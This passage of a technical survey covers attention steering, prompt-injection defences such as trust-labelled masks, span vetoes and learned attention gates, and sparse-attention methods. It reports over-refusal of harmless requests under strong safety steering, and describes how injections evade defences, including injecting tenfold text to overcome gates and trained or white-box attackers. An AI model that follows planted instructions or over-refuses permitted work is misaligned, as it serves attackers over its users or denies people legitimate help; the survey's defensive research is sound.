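These methods slow inference by widely different amounts. Li, Niu and colleagues measured an extra 0.03 seconds per sample for SEKA and 1.03 seconds for PASTA. PASTA also nearly doubled memory use. SpotLight lengthened Llama 3.1 8B's average response time on IFEval from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds. Directer reduced throughput by about 16% and was more than twice as fast as SpotLight in the same test.

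Some of these obstacles come from the software, not the mathematics. A constant bias b can be built into the keys by adding an extra entry to every query, set to 1, and an extra entry to every key, set to b · √dₖ for tokens in the span and 0 for the rest. As long as the kernel still divides by the original √dₖ, each of the span's logits rises by exactly b. Setting the query's extra entry to 0 in some heads leaves those heads unchanged, which reproduces PASTA.

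SpotLight and split-softmax need the span's current attention mass before they can adjust it. An implementation could run a fused kernel once on the span and once on the other tokens, calculate the mass from the two log-sum-exps, and then combine the two outputs in the desired proportions.

A bias can raise attention only if it reaches the attention computation. Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, biased a driving model's attention towards the vehicle ahead by adding numbers to the attention mask. The planned path shifted by up to 17 centimetres on average, but the model's written reasoning never changed, because the passes that produced the text used a fused kernel without a mask. The unchanged text was therefore not evidence that the reasoning was robust to the bias. The researchers found the problem by logging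 whether each attention call had applied the bias. They also capped the bias at 4 and did not apply it to the first four tokens, to protect the attention sink.

Directer scales keys that are already in the KV cache, so it changes how the answer's tokens attend to the instruction but not how the question's tokens attended to it during prefill.

### What goes wrong when the boost is too strong

Raising attention to an instruction may make the model start reciting it. Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to sound sad and asked it how it defines art. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the model gave a gloomy answer. At 0.4, it ignored the question and described its own sadness in words close to those of the instruction. With InstABoost, the model stayed on the subject even when the method multiplied the prompt's odds of receiving attention by 19, but the fluency rating fell from 2 to 1 on a scale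 up to 2.

A loss of accuracy is harder to notice, because the output can still have the right format. In the mathematics test above, PASTA at its usual strength produced the right format 99% of the time, while correct answers fell from 83% to 48%. In open-ended writing, the milder settings of PASTA and SpotLight lowered text quality only slightly, from 4.39 out of 5 to 4.24 with PASTA and 4.33 with SpotLight, according to a model judge.

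Boosting attention to a safety instruction can also make models refuse harmless requests. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to "blow up" on social media. Raising SpotLight's attention target increased refusals of both kinds of request. At a target of 0.1, models refused slightly fewer harmless requests on average than without steering, though two models refused slightly more. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request.

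### The Safety Operator

A boost that is the same for every request can't distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, instead rewrite the safety instruction so that it has a strong effect on harmful requests and little on others. They compare the vector that enters a feed-forward part at the last token of the request with the instruction present, A₁, and without it, A₀. The instruction's effect is then equivalent to multiplying A₀ by a matrix:

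S = I + (A₁ − A₀)A₀ᵀ / ‖A₀‖²

This matrix stretches space along one direction, by a factor of

λ = (A₁ · A₀) / ‖A₀‖² = (‖A₁‖/‖A₀‖) · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The method searches for an instruction that makes λ large on harmful requests and close to 1 on harmless ones. A weight ρ sets how much the second aim counts.

λ can be 1 even when the instruction has an effect. For example, λ is 1 when A₀ is (1, 0) and A₁ is (1, 1). The method depends on the two vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, which Dherin and colleagues say is the case in practice.

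In Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary one-sentence safety instruction cut the success rate of attacks from 26.5% to 13.8%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. Changing ρ traded off these two kinds of error, and some values reduced both on requests not used in the search. The researchers tested only models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and left comparison with attention steering to later work. The search happens before deployment, so the model can run with its normal kernels. Some versions optimise vectors that don't correspond to any text, but others add an ordinary text suffix, which also works when the deployer can't change the model's internals.

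### Choosing a method and a strength

A deployer should first try changing the prompt, which takes little effort and is possible on hosted models. They can add worked examples, repeat the instruction near the latest question, or add a correction that names what went wrong. If these changes fail and the model's internals are accessible, the deployer should next measure the instruction's attention mass at the context length where the model fails. If it is no lower than in short conversations where the model follows the instruction, raising attention is unlikely to help.

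InstABoost is the easiest method to start with because it has one setting and a predictable effect on each head. SpotLight suits conversations whose length varies a lot, since it adjusts to the current attention mass. SEKA and Directer are better for a server that must keep its fused kernels and can't add a bias, and Directer is the safer of the two for tasks where a wrong answer in the right format would cause serious problems. With any of these methods, the span should contain only text the deployer controls and should exclude the attention sink.

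A reasonable starting point is the bias that gives the instruction the same share of attention it has in a short conversation. The deployer can then try halving and doubling the factor by which this bias multiplies the odds of attending to the instruction. The best setting is the weakest one that makes the model follow the instruction about as well as stronger ones do. The strength can also vary as the model generates text. In *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) steer a model towards the question and the current step of its plan, more strongly when its token probabilities are low. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 43.4% to 50.2%, although part of the gain may come from making the model write a plan.

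Each setting needs tests of instruction following, performance on the underlying task, and refusals of harmless requests. With 200 harmless requests, the refusal rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so detecting a small increase requires a larger set. The boost is too strong if the model repeats the instruction's wording, answers a different question, gets the format right but the content wrong, or refuses requests it answered without it.

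## Blocking attention to untrusted text

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model obeys them instead of its operator or user. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in outside material such as a web page, an email or a tool's output.

Boosting attention to the system prompt still lets the model read the planted text. A more direct remedy is to limit which tokens can attend to that text. Standard attention has no such limit because, as Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need*, an attention logit contains no term for where a token came from. The markers that separate a system prompt from a web page are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines 626 attempts to pass off attack text as the model's own reasoning. The attacks succeeded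 more often when the model's internal vectors represented the text more strongly as the model's reasoning.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that an attacker can forge any separation that a model learns from the text alone. Labels that trusted software attaches outside the model avoid this problem. The application usually knows which tokens came from a web page, and in a transformer only attention can carry their content to other positions. Enforcing the labels inside attention could therefore control all of the page's influence on other positions.

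### Trust labels and a hard mask

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes Contextual Integrity Verification, which gives every token one of five trust levels, from highest to lowest: system, user, tool, document and web. The software computes a cryptographic signature from the token, its level and its position, and stops the request if a signature doesn't match. A hard mask then blocks attention between forbidden pairs of tokens in every head. The model needs no retraining.

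Gupta's main theorem concerns a token p with lower trust than a token q. It states that the derivative of q's final vector with respect to p's input vector is exactly zero. The proof goes layer by layer:

1. Before the first layer, q's vector depends only on q.
2. Feed-forward parts handle each position separately, so they can't bring in p.
3. In attention, q reads only tokens with at least its own trust. These tokens also have higher trust than p, so by the previous layer's result none of them depends on p.

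The third step blocks relay as well as the direct path. But it needs a mask that stops tokens from attending to less trusted ones, and the mask printed in the paper stops them from attending to more trusted ones instead. The printed mask would help keep a system prompt secret, but it lets the user's question attend to a web page. This doesn't look like a simple misprint, because an optional damping step in the same paper also counts the higher-trust tokens that a token can't access. Applying both masks would let tokens attend only to tokens at their own trust level.

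Even with the mask reversed, the theorem protects less than it seems to. In Gupta's example of an indirect attack, the system prompt comes first, then the user's question, then the web page, so the causal mask already prevents the prompt and the question from depending on the page. The theorem doesn't cover the answer, which is the part that matters, because generated tokens take the lowest trust level in their history. Once the context contains a web page, the answer has web-level trust and can attend to the page. A deployer could give the answer user-level trust instead, but then the model couldn't summarise the page, take a price from it or act on a tool's error message.

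Gupta tested the system on Llama 3 8B with two collections totalling 346 attack prompts. Without a defence, 54% of attacks in one collection and 48% in the other succeeded, and none succeeded with the system in place. On ten kinds of harmless task, the output matched the original on 93.1% of tokens. Average response time rose from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

The theorem can't explain all of these results. Many of the attacks were jailbreaks in the user's own message, which the answer tokens must attend to. Gupta also describes replacing only 20 decoder layers, while the proof requires the mask in all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. Zero successes in 346 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.9%, and this bound applies only to attacks like those tested.

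### A four-token test

The following example shows what each rule blocks. The context has one token each for the system prompt (trust 3), a web page (trust 1), the user's question (trust 2) and the answer. Each token has a number that measures how much of the page's content it carries. This number starts at 1 for the page and 0 for the others. In each of two layers, every token adds to its own number the average of the numbers of the tokens it can read, including itself.

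| Rule | Answer's trust | Answer can read | Page content in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | – | Everything | 0.77 |
| Answer can't read the page | – | System, question, itself | 0.11 |
| Read only equal or higher trust | 2 | System, question, itself | 0 |
| Read only equal or higher trust | 1 | Everything | 0.69 |
| Mask as printed | 2 | Page, question, itself | 1.28 |
| Mask as printed | 1 | Page, itself | 1.75 |

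If the mask only stops the answer from attending to the page directly, information from the page can still reach the answer through the question. The question receives 0.33 from the page in the first layer, and the answer receives a third of that in the second. The rule that the theorem needs prevents this because it also stops the question from attending to the page. But the rule protects the answer only if the answer has user-level trust. If the answer inherits its trust level instead, the mask as printed lets it attend to the page but not to the instructions or the question.

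Text that the model wrote earlier can also act as a relay. Suppose the model writes a note about a web page, and the software treats the note as user-level text in the next turn. Every later token can then attend to the page's content indirectly, through the note. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) prevents this by giving anything derived from several inputs the lowest trust among them. As a result, once the model has read a web page, everything it writes from that page has only web-level trust.

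### Making a passage inert

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a stricter mask called the span veto. The serving software marks a span, and no token outside it can attend to any token inside it, in any head or layer. Replacing the span with other text that has the same number of tokens then leaves every internal vector outside the span bit-for-bit identical.

This guarantee holds only if every route from the span to other positions is closed and the computation gives identical results on every run, whatever other requests share the batch. In models with recurrent layers, which pass a running state from token to token, the software must recompute the state as if the span were absent. The span's length and position can still influence the output. Padding every span to a fixed length prevents the length from revealing anything.

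Russinovich ran four tests on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, and all of them passed:

- Substituting the span's text changes no vector outside it.
- The attention mass from outside the span to inside it is exactly zero.
- Documents without a marked span produce exactly the same results as before.
- The model can't answer questions about eight facts that appear only inside the span, although it answers all eight without the mask.

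A KV cache computed while the span was visible holds information from it, so the server needs separate caches for requests with different permissions. It should also use unpredictable markers, so that text inside the span can't end it early.

Nothing in a blocked span affects the model, whether it is an injected instruction or useful information. The veto is useful when text must stay visible to people but must not affect the model, such as an applicant's ethnicity in a file. Other details in the file may still reveal the applicant's ethnicity, however. If nobody downstream needs the text, deleting it is simpler. Russinovich presents these uses as design arguments and did not test them in deployment.

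### Heads of Security

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, use a soft restriction, so that the model can still read untrusted text. The software assigns tokens to three channels:

- trusted, for the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output;
- untrusted, usually for tool output;
- template, for the chat's formatting tokens, including the first token, which usually acts as an attention sink.

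Each head learns a number g for every pairing of an attending token's channel with an attended token's channel. The head adds log σ(g) to the attention logit, where the gate σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) is between 0 and 1. This negative bias multiplies the attended token's term in the softmax sum by σ(g). Equal gates leave the attention shares unchanged. If trusted and untrusted text each have half of a head's attention, gates of about 1 and 0.1 change their shares to about 91% and 9%.

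A gate of 0.1 is equivalent to a logit bias of −2.3. An attacker can restore the injected text's old share of attention by raising its logits by 2.3 or by injecting ten times as much similar text. In this head, 100,000 tokens of gated web pages would draw as much attention as 10,000 tokens of ungated pages. Shilov and colleagues limited runs on their two main agent benchmarks to 12,288 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about very long contexts.

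**Training.** The researchers froze the model and trained only the gates, which amount to 46,080 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers × 64 heads × 9 channel pairs). Each training example contained a user's instruction and an injected one. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses, to raise the probability of the response that followed the user's instruction relative to the one that followed the injected instruction. After training, most heads shifted attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted it towards that text.

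RL-Hammer uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to write injections that work against a chosen target model. The table gives the highest success rate that any attacker achieved on 100 new cases. SecAlign, the main defense used for comparison, fine-tunes the target model to ignore injections.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
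| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The 10% came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. One trained directly against the gates reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. A better-trained attacker could do better. An attack with full access to GPT-OSS-20B's weights reached 50% success despite the gates, although it needed about three times as much computation as without them. On Llama, the same attack succeeded in 12 of 20 cases without a defence, 7 with the gates and 6 with SecAlign.

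**Loss of usefulness.** To check whether each head needs its own gates, Shilov and colleagues also tried the same fixed gate for untrusted text in every head. The table compares the two approaches in GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where an agent has to complete a user's task while tool outputs contain injected tasks. For the fixed gates, it lists the weight an untrusted token keeps relative to a trusted one.

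| Setting | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Fixed gate, 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Fixed gate, 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Fixed gate, 0.04 | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| Learned gates, mildest training | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
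| Learned gates, strongest training | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

Learned gates are clearly better than a fixed one, but models still complete fewer tasks when protection is stronger. The largest drop was in Llama 3.3 70B, whose completion rate on AgentDyn without any attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. Scores on general-knowledge tests hardly changed, but the whole prompt was labelled as trusted in those tests, so they don't measure how well the model uses untrusted text.

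The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B worse at reporting attacks. When asked to summarise emails and flag injected instructions, it flagged 11.0% of the injections without gates and 3.1% with gates. With only the gates that shift attention towards untrusted text, it flagged 28.2%, so some heads probably need to attend to an injection for the model to recognise it.

An injected instruction can also still influence the model if a summary repeats it, because the model's own output counts as trusted and gets full attention in the next step.

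Other soft designs differ in where they put the label. Zhang, Huang and Gu add a learned bias for each pair of sources and mainly suppress attention from the assistant's tokens to external text. They also add source information to the token vectors and fine-tune the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the input vectors of untrusted tokens by 90 degrees. When Shilov and colleagues applied this rotation to GPT-OSS-20B, the model completed only about 10% of AgentDojo tasks because it could rarely call tools correctly.

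### Does reading untrusted text expose control?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that a model that reads untrusted text through ordinary attention can't be perfectly protected. They require that control decisions, such as refusing a request or authorising a tool call, depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. For example, adding a meaningless string to a harmful request should not turn a refusal into compliance. Their argument has three parts:

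1. **Source recovery.** Instructions and data share a vocabulary and a vector space. The best possible classifier that sees only a vector misjudges its source with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups of vectors. The error is zero only if the groups don't overlap.
2. **Control-path exposure.** At a position that affects a control decision, a head's output is a weighted sum of values from trusted tokens plus a weighted sum from untrusted ones. If the untrusted weights add up to more than zero, untrusted content enters the computation behind the decision.
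3. **Finite training.** Training covers a limited number of encodings, so good behaviour on those can't guarantee good behaviour on all the others.

They conclude that no defence inside the shared computation can guarantee the requirement.

The second part applies to almost any transformer, since softmax gives every unmasked token some weight. But content that enters a computation may barely affect the result. Pant and colleagues have to assume that later layers don't cancel the difference in order to conclude that exposure changes behaviour. Even then, they show only that some probability changes, not by how much. A drop in the probability of refusal from 0.999 to 0.998 would violate their requirement just as a switch to compliance would.

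The conclusion is also too strong for the argument. The third part shows that finite training can't provide a guarantee, but the proof then treats the requirement as violated. A model that refuses everything would satisfy the requirement while still attending to untrusted text. In the paper's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques. The techniques changed the length and wording of some answers, which the researchers count as evidence of exposure but not as a direct violation.

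In another respect, the exposure condition is too narrow. Even when the attention weights on untrusted tokens sum to zero at the deciding position, the page can still affect the decision if that position attends to a trusted token that attended to the page, as in the second row of the four-token table.

The first part of the argument doesn't apply to Heads of Security, because its labels come from outside the model, but the second part does, because σ(g) is never zero. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured attack rates, and Shilov and colleagues don't present it as a guarantee. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an example of the separation they call for, but the second part applies to ASIDE too, because the model still attends to the rotated tokens.

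The theorem does not cover hard masks, but Pant and colleagues say that a model would be useless if none of its control positions could attend to untrusted text. That is true of a chatbot that uses the same positions to make decisions and write its answer. A system could instead separate the two tasks by masking the web page while it decides whether to call a tool, then writing the summary in a second run with the page visible.

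Shkolnikov goes further and has a fixed program outside the model choose the operation and authorise actions. The program uses only trusted inputs, while the model can read everything. The proof covers actions but not the text the model writes. To protect that text, Shkolnikov uses the model to strip commands from untrusted inputs and labels each input with its trust level. This raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%, or 87% against attackers who adapted to the defence.

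Separating instructions from data also can't stop an attacker from lying. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email whose sender requests a refund and says the department head has approved it. The risk is that the approval is fake, rather than that the email hides an instruction. A mask that hides the email also hides genuine approvals, and a gate can't check whether the claim is true.

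### What an auditor can assert

| Design | Claim an auditor can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | These attacks succeeded in a stated share of trials | Other attacks, longer contexts, relay through the model's output |
| Trust-ordered hard mask, in the corrected direction | Text below a trust level can't affect tokens above it | Answers that have the lower trust level |
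| Span veto | Any other text of the same length would have given the same output | Effects of the span's length and position |
| External monitor | Untrusted text can't authorise an action | What the model writes |

All four claims depend on correct labels. If a user pastes a web page into a message and the software labels the whole message as user text, none of the designs will treat the page as untrusted.

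With a soft gate, an auditor can read every gate value and calculate exactly how much it changes the odds for given logits, but has to measure the effect on behaviour. In one test with Llama 3.3 70B, none of 4,000 emails containing injections succeeded against the gates. For emails drawn in the same way, the true success rate is therefore below about 0.08%, with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to an attacker who can keep trying new wording.

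To audit a hard mask, the auditor checks the code, the labels and the cache, then replaces the masked text and compares the model's internal vectors outside the span. If even one bit differs, the guarantee has failed. An auditor without access to those vectors can only ask the model about facts hidden in the span. A correct answer shows that the mask isn't working, but a wrong answer doesn't show that it is. Russinovich also trained models to ignore marked text without any mask. A 120-billion-parameter version answered none of the eight questions about hidden facts, yet replacing the hidden text still changed the trained models' output scores for every document tested.

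## Limiting how much of the context is read

The masks in the previous section hide text based on its source. Many long-context systems also skip most of the context to save time. For each new token, sparse attention selects part of the KV cache and computes attention over only that part.

Tokens outside the selection get a weight of exactly zero, as some tokens do under α-entmax, but here the system drops them before computing their logits. The selection rule becomes the main control over attention, because a logit bias can't raise attention to a system prompt that the rule has left out.

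Selection also limits dispersion. For the average Gemma 2B head, one token can receive at most 0.03% of the attention among a million tokens, but selecting 2,048 of them would raise that maximum to 13%. But a token's attention can then drop suddenly to zero instead of fading as the context grows. If a rule keeps 2,048 tokens, a system prompt receives no attention once 2,048 other tokens score higher.

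### Learned indexers

DeepSeek introduced its rule for selecting tokens in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small component in each layer, the lightning indexer, scores all earlier tokens, and the layer's attention heads read only those with the highest scores. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the heads read 2,048 tokens, and Z.ai's GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 are among the models that use the same mechanism.

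For the current token t and an earlier token s, the score is

Iₜₛ = Σₕ wₜₕ · max(0, qₜₕ · kₛ)

The indexer has its own heads h, each with a query qₜₕ and a weight wₜₕ that depend on the current token. These heads share one key kₛ for each earlier token. Since each earlier token gets a single score per layer, all the attention heads in the layer read the same selected tokens.

*IndexCache* (2026) describes training the indexer in two stages. Developers first freeze the rest of the model and train the indexer to match the layer's full attention, combined across its heads. They then turn on selection and train the whole model. Because the indexer learns to match a combined distribution, a token that matters to only one head competes for selection with tokens that many heads attend to a little.

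The indexer still has to scan the whole context. According to *Multi-layer Indexer*, this scan makes up two thirds of a layer's attention computation at 128,000 tokens, so developers are looking for shortcuts. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures a shortcut by its recall, the share of the indexer's full selection that the shortcut recovers. A shortcut with perfect recall reproduces the indexer's selection, but that selection may itself be poor.

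DeepSeek's two later reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), combine selection with compression, which merges several tokens' keys and values into one cache entry.

| Model | Tokens per entry | Entries selected per layer | Recent tokens always read |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 | 1 | 2,048 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 | 512 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 1,024 | 128 |
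| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, first half | 2 | 512 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, second half | 1 | 512 | 128 |

At a million tokens, the selected entries cover about 0.4% of the context in V4-Pro and 0.05% in the second half of V4.1-Flash. V4 alternates these layers with a second kind, which V4.1-Flash lacks. The second kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, so every distant token remains available in heavily compressed form.

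Compression complicates measurement because each attention weight belongs to an entry that merges several tokens, instead of to a single token. The merge combines the tokens in different proportions for each number in the vector, so an entry's weight can't be divided exactly among them. If a system prompt ends in the middle of an entry, that entry also contains the start of the next text, and a mask can only show or hide both.

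Layers in V4.1-Flash also share selections. Of the 38 layers that read selected entries, 8 make their own selection and 30 reuse an earlier one. In the second half of the model, the first layer also picks a pool of up to 16,384 candidates, and later layers select only from this pool. If a system prompt is not in the pool, none of the 20 layers in that half can attend to it directly.

Recording these selections takes little storage. Eight lists of 512 positions take about 16 kilobytes per generated token, compared with 268 megabytes for all the attention weights of a 32-layer model at 131,072 tokens. The lists identify exactly which entries each layer could read, but they don't include the weights. The host should save them during the original run, because a replay may select different entries. V4.1-Flash rebuilds part of its cache approximately, and the result depends on how much of the prompt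 the server had already stored. DeepSeek found that this approximation barely affects response quality.

### Why a fixed number of tokens can fail

Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to one token and spreads the other 80% evenly over 99,999 tokens. If it reads only the 2,048 tokens with the largest weights, it keeps just 21.6% of the attention. Softmax rescales these weights to sum to 1, which raises the top token's weight from 20% to 92%. The head's output is then almost a copy of that token's value, instead of mostly an average over the whole context.

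Desai and colleagues measured how much token selection lowers a model's score, using an oracle that computes every logit and keeps the tokens with the largest. When the oracle kept 2% of the tokens, Llama 3.2 3B scored 41.6, compared with 66.3 with full attention, and Qwen3-30B scored 90.6, compared with 91.0. Both models were trained with full attention. DeepSeek trains its models with token selection, so their attention heads can adapt to it.

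*Tactic* proposes keeping a fixed share of the attention, which avoids the error but may save little. In the example, the head would have to read 87,500 tokens to keep 90% of the attention.

### How vAttention works

vAttention, from Desai and colleagues, reads the important tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a random sample. For each head and each new token, it does the following:

1. It selects the first tokens of the context, where attention sinks usually are, and a window of the most recent tokens. The experiments use 128 of each.
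2. It adds the tokens that an existing top-k method predicts will have the largest logits.
3. It draws a small random sample from the remaining tokens to estimate how much their terms in the softmax sum vary.
4. From this estimate, it calculates how large the final sample must be and draws it.
5. It multiplies each sampled token's term by the number of remaining tokens divided by the sample size, so that the sample stands in for all of them.

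In the example above, a sample of 2,000 tokens would restore the top token's weight to 20%, because each sampled token would count about 50 times.

**The guarantee.** The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. An approximation has an (ε, δ) guarantee if, for any input,

P( ‖approximate − exact‖ / ‖exact‖ > ε ) < δ

With the error tolerance and the failure probability both set to 0.05, the result would differ from the full-attention result by more than 5% of the latter's length in fewer than one draw in twenty.

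**The sample size.** For the softmax denominator D, the sample size b has to satisfy

b ≥ (z · r · σ / (ε · D))²

Here r is the number of remaining tokens, σ is the standard deviation of their exponentiated logits, and z comes from the normal distribution (1.96 for a δ of 0.05). If the remaining tokens contribute 80% of D and their standard deviation equals their mean, the sample must contain about 980 tokens for an ε of 0.05. If the top-k step captures more of the attention, so that the remaining tokens contribute only 20%, about 60 are enough. The context length cancels out of this calculation, and halving ε quadruples the sample.

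A head's output is a numerator, the weighted sum of value vectors, divided by the denominator D. The formula for the numerator has the same form as the one for the denominator. If the numerator is accurate to within ε₁ and the denominator to within ε₂ (which must be below 0.5), the output is accurate to within 2(ε₁ + ε₂), and the failure probabilities add up. Guaranteeing the whole output therefore takes many samples. If the tolerance and failure probability are split evenly between the numerator and denominator, the denominator alone would need about 20,600 samples in the 80% case. Several of the paper's tests guarantee only the denominator's accuracy.

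The formula assumes that the sample is large enough for its average to follow a normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption, but in a test on Llama 3.1 8B it required 2.8 times as many samples.

The variance estimate is a weaker point. Suppose the top-k step misses a token that should get 30% of the attention in a context of 100,000 tokens. A preliminary sample of 2.5% of the tokens has a 97.5% chance of missing it too. The estimated variance will then be far too low, and the final sample will probably also miss the token. The guarantee would appear to hold even though the output is badly wrong. This could happen with a single fact or a short planted instruction.

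**Results.** RULER-HARD is a set of seven RULER tasks on which top-k methods do poorly. The table shows average scores at 32,000 tokens when the sparse methods read 10% of the cache. HashAttention is a practical top-k method that compares short binary codes instead of full keys.

| Model | Full attention | HashAttention | vAttention with HashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.7 | 81.9 | 86.6 |
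| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 65.4 | 60.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1 | 54.7 | 56.9 |

Sampling added about 4.5 points in two of the models but closed less than a quarter of the gap in Mistral. The researchers report full quality when reading as few as one token in twenty (20-fold sparsity). However, their most accurate version would save little in practice because it relies on the oracle, which computes every logit. With HashAttention, vAttention scored 35.0% on competition mathematics problems with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 36.7% for full attention.

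In the retrieval tests, the models processed the documents with full attention and used sparse attention only for the question and the answer. When Desai and colleagues tested another sampling method, MagicPig, it scored 60 on one task under this procedure and 90 when the question also had full attention. With full attention, the question's tokens already contained the information needed for the answer.

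### From one head to the whole model

vAttention's guarantee covers one head at one step, because controlling the error in a whole layer or in the model's behaviour is mathematically much harder. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. With a δ of 0.05, the guarantee allows about 51 of them to exceed the tolerance at every generated token. Reducing δ to 0.05/1,024 would keep all of them within it at 95% of tokens, but by the formula above each sample would have to be 4.3 times larger.

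Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. Desai and colleagues use a simple model in which each layer adds an error of typical size ε. If ε is 5%, the total after 32 layers is about 28% if the errors are random and 160% if they all point the same way. Random sampling has an advantage over top-k selection here, because top-k always leaves out the same kind of token.

Even a small approximation error can omit an important part of the context. If an instruction supplies 3% of a head's output, an approximation can drop the instruction entirely and remain within a guaranteed 5% tolerance. The same could happen in every head that attends to the instruction, and the model could then ignore it even though each head's error is within the tolerance.

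In tests, a layer's average error rose almost in proportion to ε. Adjusting ε is therefore a reliable way to trade accuracy for speed, but a developer still has to measure how the model behaves at each value.

### Stratified Sparse Attention

vAttention's random sample treats all the remaining tokens alike, although some deserve much more attention than others. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Sparse Attention*, favour the more promising ones. The group includes three of vAttention's developers.

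The method converts approximate scores into probabilities. Given a budget of k tokens, it scales the probabilities until they sum to k, with each capped at 1. It always reads the tokens that reach the cap and samples the others in proportion to their probabilities. It then divides each sampled token's term by its chance of selection, so that tokens that are more likely to be sampled don't count too heavily.

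The table shows RULER-HARD scores when the methods read only 2% of the cache. PQCache is a top-k method that searches compressed keys, and vAttention uses its scores.

| Model and context length | Full attention | PQCache | vAttention | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 | 88.8 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 | 71.3 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 47.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B, 128,000 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 69.3 |
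| Qwen3.5-9B, 128,000 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 91.5 |

Across five models and three lengths, vAttention did worse than plain PQCache in 12 of 15 cases. It could probably read too few tokens to draw the sample its guarantee requires, and the sampled tokens replace some of the top-k tokens.

Joshi and colleagues also prove an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖approximate − exact‖ ≤ ε · ‖V‖₂

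provided that the number of draws is at least 21 · A² · ρ² · (2 + ε)²/ε² · ln(4/δ). A is the attention mass on the tokens left for sampling. ρ measures how badly the approximate scores underestimate any of these tokens, and equals 1 if the scores are perfect. ‖V‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix of value vectors can stretch a vector.

Unlike vAttention's formula, this bound doesn't rely on the normal distribution, but its tolerance is relative to ‖V‖₂, which grows with the context, whereas vAttention's is relative to the output. With 100,000 value vectors of length 1 and 128 entries each, ‖V‖₂ is at least 28. An ε of 0.05 then allows an error of 1.4, although the output itself can't be longer than 1. Limiting the error to 0.05 would take 4.6 million draws, even with perfect scores and an A of 0.2. Finding the true ρ also requires computing full attention. The bound shows why better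 scores and a smaller remainder help, but vAttention's guarantee is more useful for setting a tolerance.

### Models that choose what to read

A model can also decide for itself when it needs distant text. In September 2026, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, introduced Declarative Attention. The prompt divides the context into numbered segments of about 2,048 tokens and asks the model to write a tag before each stretch of reasoning. The tag selects one of three modes:

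- **Global:** the model can attend to every segment.
- **Focus:** it can attend only to the segments it names.
- **Local:** it can attend to none of them.

In every mode, the system instruction, the user's question and the model's output stay visible. The serving software reads the tags and removes the other segments from the list of cache blocks that the attention kernel can read. The model needs no retraining, and standard fused kernels still work.

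On 15 long-context tasks, the method reduced the number of tokens attended to during decoding by 52.0% in Gemma-4-31B and 31.1% in Qwen-3.6-27B. Accuracy fell by 1.27 and 2.75 percentage points, respectively. Estimated decoding time fell by less, 29% and 23%, partly because the models wrote longer answers. Small models used the tags less reliably. Focus mode succeeded 58% of the time in Gemma-4-E4B and 99% in the largest models.

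*On-Demand Attention* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that makes a similar decision without tags. The model first computes each token using only the first 4 and the latest 2,048 tokens of the context. A small added network, the recall head, then estimates how much full attention would improve the prediction. If the estimated gain is large enough, the model computes the token again with the whole context. The researchers train only the recall head, on the difference between the log-probabilities that the two computations give to the correct next token.

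| Model | RULER, full attention | RULER, local only | RULER, On-Demand | Tokens recomputed |
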